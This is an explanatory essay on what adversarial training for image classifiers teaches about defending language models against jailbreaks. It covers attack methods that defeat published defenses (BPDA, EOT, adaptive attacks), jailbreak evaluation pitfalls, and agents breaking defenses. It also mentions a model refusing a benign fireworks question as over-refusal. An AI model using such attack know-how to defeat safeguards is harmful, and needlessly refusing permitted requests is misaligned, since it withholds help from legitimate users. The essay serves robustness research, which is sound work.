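# What a decade of adversarial training for image classifiers teaches about defending language models against jailbreaks

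## Adversarial training and refusal training: how each is set up

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. With pictures, the alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. The best-known defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it and also teach it the right answer on the attacked inputs. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, have a similar problem. In refusal training, developers fine-tune them to decline harmful requests, but people then find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce the harmful content anyway.

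Adversarial training and refusal training both expose a model to attacks and correct its answers. Writing both procedures in the same notation makes it easier to see where they differ.

### Small changes that flip a label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture x, chose a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, such that the network f returned f(x + r) = l and x + r was still a valid picture. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate numerical search. For every network they studied and every picture they sampled, the search found a change that a viewer could hardly see.

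Random noise does far less damage than optimized changes. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% of the digits right when heavy noise made them hardly readable. It got none of the optimized examples right, although those changes were roughly a sixteenth of the size. Some of the examples also fooled networks that were not used to find them, at rates between 2% and 87% depending on the pair of MNIST models.

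*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simple arithmetic explanation for adversarial examples. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker may change each of n values by at most ε, and the weights have an average size of m, the score can shift by up to ε × m × n. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of values, even though the limit on each value stays the same.

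A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three color values each, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier gives each number a weight of +0.02 or −0.02, and a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "truck". The attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range, so they lower every number with a positive weight by that amount and raise every number with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.00063, for a total of 1.93. A cat picture with a score of +1.5 ends at −0.43, and the classifier returns "truck". (This assumes that no number is so close to 0 or 1 that the change would push it out of range.) Changes of 7/255 would also have flipped the label, but 6/255 would have left the score just above zero. If the attacker had raised or lowered each number at random, the score would typically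 have moved by only about 0.035, because most of the changes would have cancelled out.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same thing in a linear classifier that they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on digits altered by at most 0.25 per pixel. For deep networks, which are not linear, they used the gradient of the loss. The loss is the number that training lowers, and its gradient with respect to the picture gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise it. Their fast gradient sign method moves every value by ε in that direction in a single step. It raised the error rate of one MNIST network to 89.4%.

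Researchers still dispute whether linearity is the real cause of adversarial examples in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly non-linear behavior even very close to a given picture, and more of it in the directions that the fast gradient sign method picks than in random ones. The arithmetic still holds for linear classifiers, but for deep ones it is probably only an illustration of how small changes add up.

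### What the attacker may change, know and want

A claim that a defense works means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they know and what they want. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense itself, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim.

Image research usually limits the attacker to a norm ball, the set of inputs within a fixed distance of an original. The distance is most often the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm), so a ball of radius 8/255 contains every picture that differs from the original by at most 8/255 in each value. The cat picture above stayed inside that ball. The ball is a poor model of human eyesight. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a picture shifted by one pixel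 looks the same to a person but lies far outside the ball. Noise on a clean, even surface can be plain to see and still lie inside it. But the ball gives researchers a fixed task on which to compare defenses. Carlini and colleagues add that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, though success inside it doesn't guarantee success outside.

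A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. In both cases, Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a principle cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. Standard attacks at their default settings are a weak test because their designers tuned them against older defenses, and they may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness.

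Random testing is even weaker. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for one.

### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated adversarial training as one optimization problem. Write θ for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label, L for the loss, δ for a change to the picture and S for the set of allowed changes. E stands for the average over pictures and their labels. The objective is:

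> min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization, in brackets, is the attacker's task of finding the allowed change to this picture that most increases the network's loss. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights so that the loss is low even with that change. If training could bring the whole expression close to zero, no change in S would fool the network, including changes nobody had thought of, because the maximum is taken over every change in S.

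For a linear classifier the inner problem has an exact answer, which Goodfellow and colleagues worked out for logistic regression. The worst change always costs ε times the summed sizes of the weights, so training on the worst case means subtracting that amount (1.93 in the example) from every picture's margin before computing the loss. Deep networks offer no such shortcut. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches step by step:

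1. Start from a random point inside the ball around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture's values at the current point.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the ball to the nearest allowed value, and do the same for values outside the valid range of a picture. This is the projection.
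5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of rounds and keep the final point.

With Π for the projection, one step is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))). For CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures in ten classes with 3,072 values each, training used 7 steps of size α = 2 with ε = 8, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. A value of 100 may then move between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient points upward every time, the first five steps take it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth takes it to 109, which the projection pulls back to 108, and it is still at 108 after the seventh.

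During training, developers run this search on each picture in a batch, then update the weights using the altered pictures and their original labels. Danskin's theorem says that for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst point gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the worst-case loss fell steadily. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attacker using only gradients would do much better, though they conceded that isolated worse points might exist.

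Adversarial training depends heavily on how well the inner search works. In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", a network trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method and a large ε learned to handle the narrow set of changes that method produces, but had no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD). A CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD in the inner loop classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack, which the paper calls far from satisfactory.

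### Refusal training in the same notation

Refusal training in its plain form sorts prompts into two bins. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the version that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used for its model o3: the model should comply fully with a safe prompt and decline an unsafe one. Now x is a prompt, and y is the wanted response, either a helpful answer or a refusal. To include jailbreaks, let p be a harmful request and τ a way of rewriting it, for instance by wrapping it in a roleplay, and let T be the set of rewritings to defend against. Then the objective looks familiar:

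> min over θ of E [ max over τ in T of L(θ, τ(p), refusal) ]

In practice, T is mostly a list of jailbreaks that somebody has already found or that a program can generate. For example, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing, and pairs each with a jailbroken version. The training pushes the model to answer the jailbroken version with the same refusal it gives to the plain one. The paper describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, which is also a fair description of an adversarial image. But the notation specifies less for language models than it did for image classifiers.

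For prompts, the set of allowed changes, T, has no natural boundary. A prompt has no pixel values to keep within 8/255 of the original. Counting altered words would not help much, since a roleplay can replace nearly every word and leave the request intact, while a single new word can make a dangerous request innocent. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that image researchers needed a bound because an attack on a classifier is interesting only if the picture still shows what it showed before. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the label "dog" is correct. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the prompt was, so the attacker may write anything.

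The bound also let the trainer label altered images without asking anyone, because a slightly altered cat is still a cat. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as a labeler that "copies labels from nearby points". The trainer can do the same for a jailbreak made from a known harmful request, and the consistency method depends on this. An arbitrary prompt from a stranger has no original to copy a label from. Yuan and colleagues give a pair of prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material. The model o3 refused the one with the more suspicious wording and fully answered the other, though a fireworks professional could have written either.

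When training GPT-5, OpenAI addressed this by grading the answer instead of the prompt. Each response gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful answer gets little, while a refusal that offers good alternatives can still score well. Training then depends less on guessing the user's intent and more on the person or model that assigns s.

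Failure is harder to measure for language models than for image classifiers. A classifier fails when its label differs from the correct one, which a program can check, but harm has no formal definition. Early jailbreak tests searched responses for stock refusal phrases, and most researchers now use a second language model as a judge. Rando and colleagues list problems with this approach, including that many setups count any response other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the response is harmless. A correct score can also be misleading. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing from it.

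### Attack success rate, held-out attacks and over-refusal

Jailbreak research usually reports the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. An attacker may get many tries at each request, and one success is enough. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of tries can affect the rate. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on a single try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The paper's example is a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model that Meta released in 2023, in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second was scored on a single response.

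Errors by the judge also distort the measured attack success rate. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two models have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's errors split differently between false positives and false negatives. They also found that in one published set of ten "harmful" political prompts, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if fulfilled. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries, the judge and the list of requests, and comparing rates across papers that differ on these is of little use.

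A held-out attack is a kind of attack that was absent from training. A test on new requests does not necessarily include one. The consistency-training paper, for example, tests on 100 HarmBench requests that were absent from training, but they come in the same format as the training set, so the kind of jailbreak is not new. Carlini and colleagues warned image researchers against using the same attack for training and testing, because the defense may have overfitted to it.

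A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and is useless. Over-refusal, or declining harmless requests, is the counterpart of an image classifier's loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Researchers can measure that loss as one number on a fixed test set, but there is no complete list of harmless uses of a language model, so they have to sample them. Yuan and colleagues, for example, sorted about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic into benign, dual-use and malicious, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness in each group.

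For a decade, image researchers defended classifiers against attackers who could change an image only within a fixed limit, called the norm ball, and nobody disputed the correct label. Even so, Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers quickly broke most published defenses. Developers who train language models against jailbreaks have neither advantage. Some of the failures with images may have come from how people built and tested defenses, in which case the same mistakes and remedies should appear with text. Some of the successes may have depended on the norm ball. Developers need to know which lessons they can still use when an attacker may write any text at all.

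## Image defenses that failed once attacks were fitted to them

When researchers broke a published image defense, they often found that adversarial examples still existed and that the defense had only stopped the search used in its original evaluation from finding them.

### Defensive distillation and the ten detectors

An early case is defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015. A classifier gives each class a raw score and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which can first divide them by a number called the temperature, normally 1. Developers train one network at a high temperature, train a second at the same temperature to reproduce the first's probabilities, and run the second at a temperature of 1. Papernot and colleagues reported that this cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to under 0.5%.

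The improvement came from rounding. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns scores roughly 100 times larger than usual to make up for the division, and the scores stay that large when it runs at a temperature of 1. If the correct class leads by 5 in an ordinary network, the runner-up has a probability of about 0.7%, and an attacker can use the gradient to raise it. With a lead of 500, the runner-up's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient becomes zero too, so an attack that follows it never changes the picture. But multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change any label, so the network still gets the same nearby pictures wrong. In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner computed the loss from the raw scores instead of the probabilities, and their attacks succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

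Other researchers tried to detect and reject altered pictures instead of labeling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors in 2017 and evaded all of them with attacks that took the detector into account, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. Some failed even against an attacker who did not know about the detector. Carlini and colleagues later discouraged others from citing that easier test to justify assuming an uninformed attacker, and wrote that Carlini and Wagner regretted not having made this clear.

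### Nine defenses from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that were claimed, without proof, to be robust against white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which don't help an attacker find adversarial examples even though those examples still exist. The paper described three kinds of obfuscated gradients and a way to attack defenses that rely on each.

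Shattered gradients come from a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defenses, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros that shows how many thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, because both are above the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 but below 0.7. The code changes only when the value crosses a threshold, and there it jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

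Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker get around a step that blocks gradients. The attacker runs the image through the real defense to get the network's output, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function replaced that step. For thermometer encoding, the gradient computation replaces each digit with a ramp that measures how far the color value lies above that digit's threshold. The resulting gradient is approximate, so the attack often needs more steps, but the errors average out well enough over many steps to find adversarial examples.

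The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with adversarial training and 50% without it. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.031, or about 8/255. The paper's own attack worked directly on the encoding's ones and zeros. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80%, then switched to BPDA and reduced accuracy to 30%. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 0%, and to 1% with only about half the allowed change. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50%, so the encoding had made the network weaker. The network had been trained only against the paper's own weak attack, so its training had not included the stronger examples.

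Stochastic gradients come from defenses that act randomly each time they classify a picture. One of the nine resized every picture by a random amount and then padded it at random, so a gradient that was right for one random choice was wrong for the next. The paper on this defense reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack, on pictures the network normally got right, and dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Expectation over Transformation (EOT) gets around the randomness by averaging the gradient over a sample of random choices at every step. An attacker doesn't need to try every choice, because a picture that fools the network across a moderate sample will usually fool it on the rest. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out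 of ten.

Defenses that run a network many times in a row, each time on its own previous output, cause vanishing or exploding gradients, which shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each input with a close match from a model that generates pictures. An attacker can get around this by searching over the generator's input instead of the pixels. Every candidate is then a picture the generator can produce, so the replacement step should leave it unchanged. Athalye and colleagues used this search to find adversarial examples that would have defeated a perfect version of Defense-GAN. The real version was imprecise and altered them, so the team used BPDA instead and succeeded 45% of the time.

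The table shows how much accuracy each defense kept against attacks that stayed within the limits given in its original paper. The tests used ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) for input transformations and random resizing, MNIST for Defense-GAN, and CIFAR-10 for the rest.

| Defense | What it does | Gradient problem | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns color values into ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% (30% with adversarial training) |
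| Input transformations | Compress or rebuild the picture | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks by an input's distance from its neighbors | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture toward higher probability under a generative model | Vanishing | 9% |
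| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a generated one | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | Trains on attacked pictures | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on attacks made for another network | None | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues counted six defenses as fully broken, Defense-GAN as partly broken, and the two forms of adversarial training as unbroken. Those two kept their claimed accuracy partly because the original papers had already tested them against strong attacks and reported the low accuracy that resulted. The result for cascade adversarial training is weaker than it looks, because the attack was allowed only half the usual change to each image, and PGD training keeps over 70% accuracy at that size.

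The study also listed five signs of obfuscated gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

In each case, an attacker with more power or information does no better than a weaker one, which suggests that the stronger attack is not working properly. The original results for thermometer encoding included such a case. Adversarial examples made for a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

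### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests of their own

After 2018, researchers proposing new defenses largely accepted that they had to try adaptive attacks. The share who did so rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). The team chose thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences and broke all of them with well-known techniques. It picked the thirteen to cover different ideas, so they are not a random sample, but it did not drop any that proved hard to break. It contacted the group behind each defense, and all agreed that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

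A common mistake was to test a new defense with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without refitting the attack. One of the thirteen defenses was a detector that adds random noise to a picture and checks how much the class scores move. Its designers assumed that adversarial examples are more fragile than ordinary pictures. They tested it with PGD and with EOT, and claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks.

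Tramèr and colleagues found that the detector's measurement is the sum of two parts, one that is large if noise easily changes the label and one that is large if the network is very confident without noise. The detector caught PGD because PGD pushes the loss as high as it can, which produces abnormally confident mistakes. It also caught attacks that look for the smallest possible change, because they stop right at the border between two classes, where noise easily flips the label.

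The team therefore took an ordinary picture from another class and searched for a change that would give the attacked picture the same scores. The network was then about as confident as usual, and noise did not affect it much more than usual. A simple version of the detector caught 17% of these examples, and a more elaborate one caught 10%. When the team also averaged over the noise with EOT, the detector caught none. The defense's own evaluation had also used EOT, but it had kept PGD's original goal, which made the attack detectable.

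Another of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, destroys gradients on purpose. In every layer it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can change which values it keeps. The original paper claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when the defense was combined with adversarial training. Its evaluation used gradient attacks of only 20 to 40 steps and adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of the network. Such transferred examples usually succeed less than half the time, so they were unlikely to refute a claim of 50%. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope at each step by averaging gradients at 20,000 random points nearby. After 100 steps, their attack had reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

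Some defenses failed with almost no attack. One relied so heavily on randomness that it mislabeled unaltered test pictures 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until the defense mislabeled it.

### Why a cheap test kept going wrong

Carlini described these failures to AI alignment researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said that anyone who can train a classifier with gradient descent can attack it the same way, by adjusting the input instead of the weights, whereas nobody can run gradient descent on an ordinary compiled program to find its bugs. In principle, this makes classifiers unusually easy to test.

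Carlini showed how badly a defense's own evaluation can go wrong. He used the code supplied with a defense paper at IEEE S&P, one of the top computer-security conferences. The classifier labeled 92% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. When he ran the supplied attack on a subset of the pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack is supposed to lower it. He changed one character so that the attack minimized the loss instead of maximizing it, and accuracy fell to about 5%. The gradients in the original test had evidently been pointing the wrong way.

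Carlini didn't name the defense in the talk, but it was probably Sabre, which IEEE S&P accepted in 2024. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), he traced Sabre's apparent robustness to a bug in the evaluation code, which applied a BPDA stand-in where it did not belong. Fixing one line cut its accuracy under attack to 0%. Sabre's developers responded by adding a component that was not in their paper, but the new code lacked a stand-in around a rounding step that needed one. Changing another line broke that version too. A third version changed about 300 lines of code, and Carlini broke it by disabling one of them.

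Carlini (2024) argued in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that reviewers could have caught the problem from the published figures. The defense's paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5. Pixels run from 0 to 1, so that attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform gray, and with ten digits to choose from, no classifier can then score above about 10%. The paper also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under one, explaining that the defense removes noise and so improves accuracy. Carlini replied that if this were true, leaving the pictures unchanged would be a stronger attack than the one used to test the defense.

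A badly applied attack and a strong defense can produce the same test result, and the people running the test have usually just spent months building the defense. Carlini and colleagues wrote that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how they were applied. Researchers also had poor examples to learn from. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that papers on broken defenses typically presented only the final, successful attack, without the failed attempts that led to it, and they suspected that this encouraged others to copy attacks instead of designing them.

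Few people checked the results either. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defenses, only one re-tested earlier ones. Checking was also slow. In the ICLR 2018 study, rebuilding the defenses took five times longer than attacking them. Carlini said he did not know why reviewers still accepted such papers in 2024, but guessed that people don't realize how hard the problem is. He thought reviewers should be as suspicious of robustness claims as they would be of a claimed solution to a famous open problem in mathematics, which they would ask an expert to check.

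### Checklists, AutoAttack and what a pass can prove

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues turned the known evaluation mistakes into a checklist. It includes steps such as doubling the number of attack steps to see whether more attacks succeed, trying attacks that don't use gradients, and plotting accuracy against the size of the allowed change until accuracy reaches zero. Research habits improved. Only four of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses came with complete code, whereas Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defenses they studied. But Carlini and colleagues warned that the checklist's items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some of the strongest defenses, including PGD training, do not satisfy all of them, and a useless defense might satisfy every one.

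Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even authors who tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for each new defense, and built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings:

- Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with large steps and halve them when progress slows, then continue from the best point so far.
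- A third looks for the smallest change that flips the label.
- The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients.

A picture counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

One of the PGD versions uses a new loss to avoid the rounding problem that had made defensive distillation look strong. The loss divides the gap between the correct class and its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 9, 5 and 1 for a correctly labeled picture, the ratio is 4/8, or 0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives 400/800, which is the same ratio, so inflated scores no longer weaken the attack. Croce and Hein found the same problem in a CIFAR-10 model from 2019. The model kept 79.67% accuracy against their PGD variant with the standard loss, but only 41.16% against the variant with the new loss.

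Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, it found lower accuracy than the models' authors had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its authors had restarted their own attack 180 times. Researchers now had a practical test that did not depend on how hard a defense's authors had tried to break it.

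But AutoAttack was still a fixed set of attacks. It left k-winners-take-all with 18.5% accuracy, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for that defense left 0.16%. Croce and Hein themselves recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test. To expose its weaknesses, Boytsov (2025) used ensembles of classifiers that hide their gradients. One ensemble scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack test, but an adaptive attack cut that to 18.2%.

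The five signs of obfuscated gradients have the same limitation. The paper that introduced them said the list might be incomplete, but other researchers began to treat a defense that showed none of the signs as robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, a defense that injects random noise into a network's weights and shows none of the five signs. On 100 classes of ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the defense raised accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 44.50%, which was worse than the same network without the noise.

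Adapting an attack to a new defense is harder to automate than running a fixed attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al.) tested language-model agents on breaking published defenses. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defenses presented as clean, homework-style exercises, but only 37% of the same kind of defense in its original research code. Agents have improved a great deal since those tests, whose models included Claude Opus 4, so the 37% is probably out of date.

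Attacks can show only an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy, because even a model that withstands every available attack might fail against a better one. Showing that accuracy cannot fall below some level requires a mathematical proof that covers every allowed change to the image. Croce and Hein tested one MNIST model that had such a proof. Its guaranteed accuracy was 93.32%, and AutoAttack left it at 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy on those test images lies between the two. The guarantee covers only the images that the developers checked, and for larger problems the provable levels were far below what adversarial training seemed to achieve. For most of the models they tested, Croce and Hein could give only the upper limit.

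## Adversarial training with projected gradient descent, inside and outside its norm ball

Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) kept its claimed accuracy when Athalye and colleagues attacked it in 2018, and most image defenses that have held up since build on it. But it mainly protects a network against image changes of the kind and size used in training. Accuracy against those changes has risen slowly and required increasing amounts of computation. The protection is weaker against other changes, and the training sometimes makes a network easier to fool with them.

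### The first PGD-trained networks

Mądry and colleagues trained one network on MNIST's handwritten digits, letting the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained another on CIFAR-10's small photographs, with a limit of 8/255. The table shows each network's accuracy on test images.

| Test | MNIST, changes up to 0.3 | CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
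| Unaltered pictures | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD examples made for a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

Both networks were less accurate against an attacker who had their weights than against one who had to use a copy, as is normal when gradients work properly.

Digits are an easy case because their pixels are nearly all black or white. After a change of 0.3, a black pixel is still at most 0.3 and a white one at least 0.7, so a network that rounds every pixel at 0.5 undoes the attack. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their MNIST network had learned something close to this. Accuracy fell sharply once the changes went a little past 0.3. Photographs have too many intermediate shades for rounding to work, which is probably a large part of why the CIFAR-10 figure was only half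 as high.

Network size also mattered. Very small MNIST networks trained with PGD gave every digit the same label. On CIFAR-10, a wider network raised accuracy against PGD attacks from 43.7% to 45.8% and accuracy on unaltered images from 79.4% to 87.3%.

### Why the search has to run throughout training

PGD training takes a lot of computation because it repeats the search for the worst change every time it uses a picture. The search has to be repeated because the worst change depends on the current weights. In the linear cat-and-truck classifier, the sign of each weight determined the direction of the change. If a developer made the adversarial examples once and trained on the stored copies, some weights would change sign during training, and the attacker's best change would then be different. The stored pictures would only train the classifier to resist attacks on its earlier weights.

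Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this by making new examples throughout training with the one-step fast gradient sign method. The error rate of their MNIST network on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But one step uses only the slope of the loss at the starting point, and a network can lower its training loss by making that slope misleading. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on one-step examples. It correctly labeled 95.1% of one-step examples and 90.3% of unaltered pictures, but 0.0% of PGD examples. It did better on one-step examples than on unaltered pictures because the attack uses the correct label to choose the direction of the change, and the network had learned to infer the label from the change.

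Florian Tramèr and colleagues found in 2017 that one-step training makes the loss surface curve sharply around each image, so the gradient there is a poor guide to the loss a little further away. An attacker who took a small random step before following the gradient got past the defense. They proposed ensemble adversarial training, which also uses examples made for several other networks with fixed weights, so that the network being trained cannot influence those examples. This helped against attackers who made their examples for other networks, but much less against an attacker with the defended network's weights. Other researchers later found ways to lower its accuracy with examples made for other networks too.

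A random start partly rescued one-step training. In 2020 Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter began each one-step search at a random point in the ball and trained a CIFAR-10 network to about 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tests ten published models, lists theirs at 43.21%. That is close to the roughly 44% that Mądry's network, which took much more computation to train, later scored under AutoAttack. The method can suffer what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD drops from its normal level to zero within a few passes through the data while accuracy on one-step examples stays high.

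The risk grows with the size of the ball. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares the one-step method N-FGSM with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes. At 8/255, the two reach 22.68% and 23.78% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 32/255, N-FGSM falls to 0.00% and PGD training to 4.13%. The search used in training has to be strong enough for the ball it covers, and testing with the same weak search will not reveal the problem.

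### Records on CIFAR-10 since 2019

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began in 2020, scores image classifiers with AutoAttack. It generally excludes models that use randomness, block gradients or run an optimization for each input, since fixed attacks give unreliable results on them. Its busiest track is CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255.

The early gains came from data. In 2019 Yair Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabeled photographs to the training set, using labels from an ordinary classifier. In 2020 Sven Gowal and colleagues combined extra photographs with a much larger network. In 2023 Zekai Wang and colleagues replaced the photographs with up to 50 million artificial ones made by an image generator. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) took this approach further, and *MeanSparse* (Amini,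 Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modified the resulting network after training.

| Year | Model | Main change | Unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | Extra unlabeled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | Larger network, extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | Generated pictures | 93.3% | 70.7% |
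| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | More generated pictures, larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | Filter added after training | 93.6% | 75.3% |

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million samples, with seven generated images for every real one, and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a very large run for a dataset of tiny images. Part of their gain came from using computation more efficiently. They trained a range of networks, fitted formulas to the results and found that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more data with the same amount of computation, then scored 71.59%, about a point more than the older network with 267 million weights.

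The last entry in the table, MeanSparse, deserves more caution. It puts a filter before each activation function (the step in a layer that makes a network non-linear). The filter replaces any internal value close to its training-set average with that average. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the picture but can be exploited by an attacker. The filter also has zero slope in that region, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks gradients.

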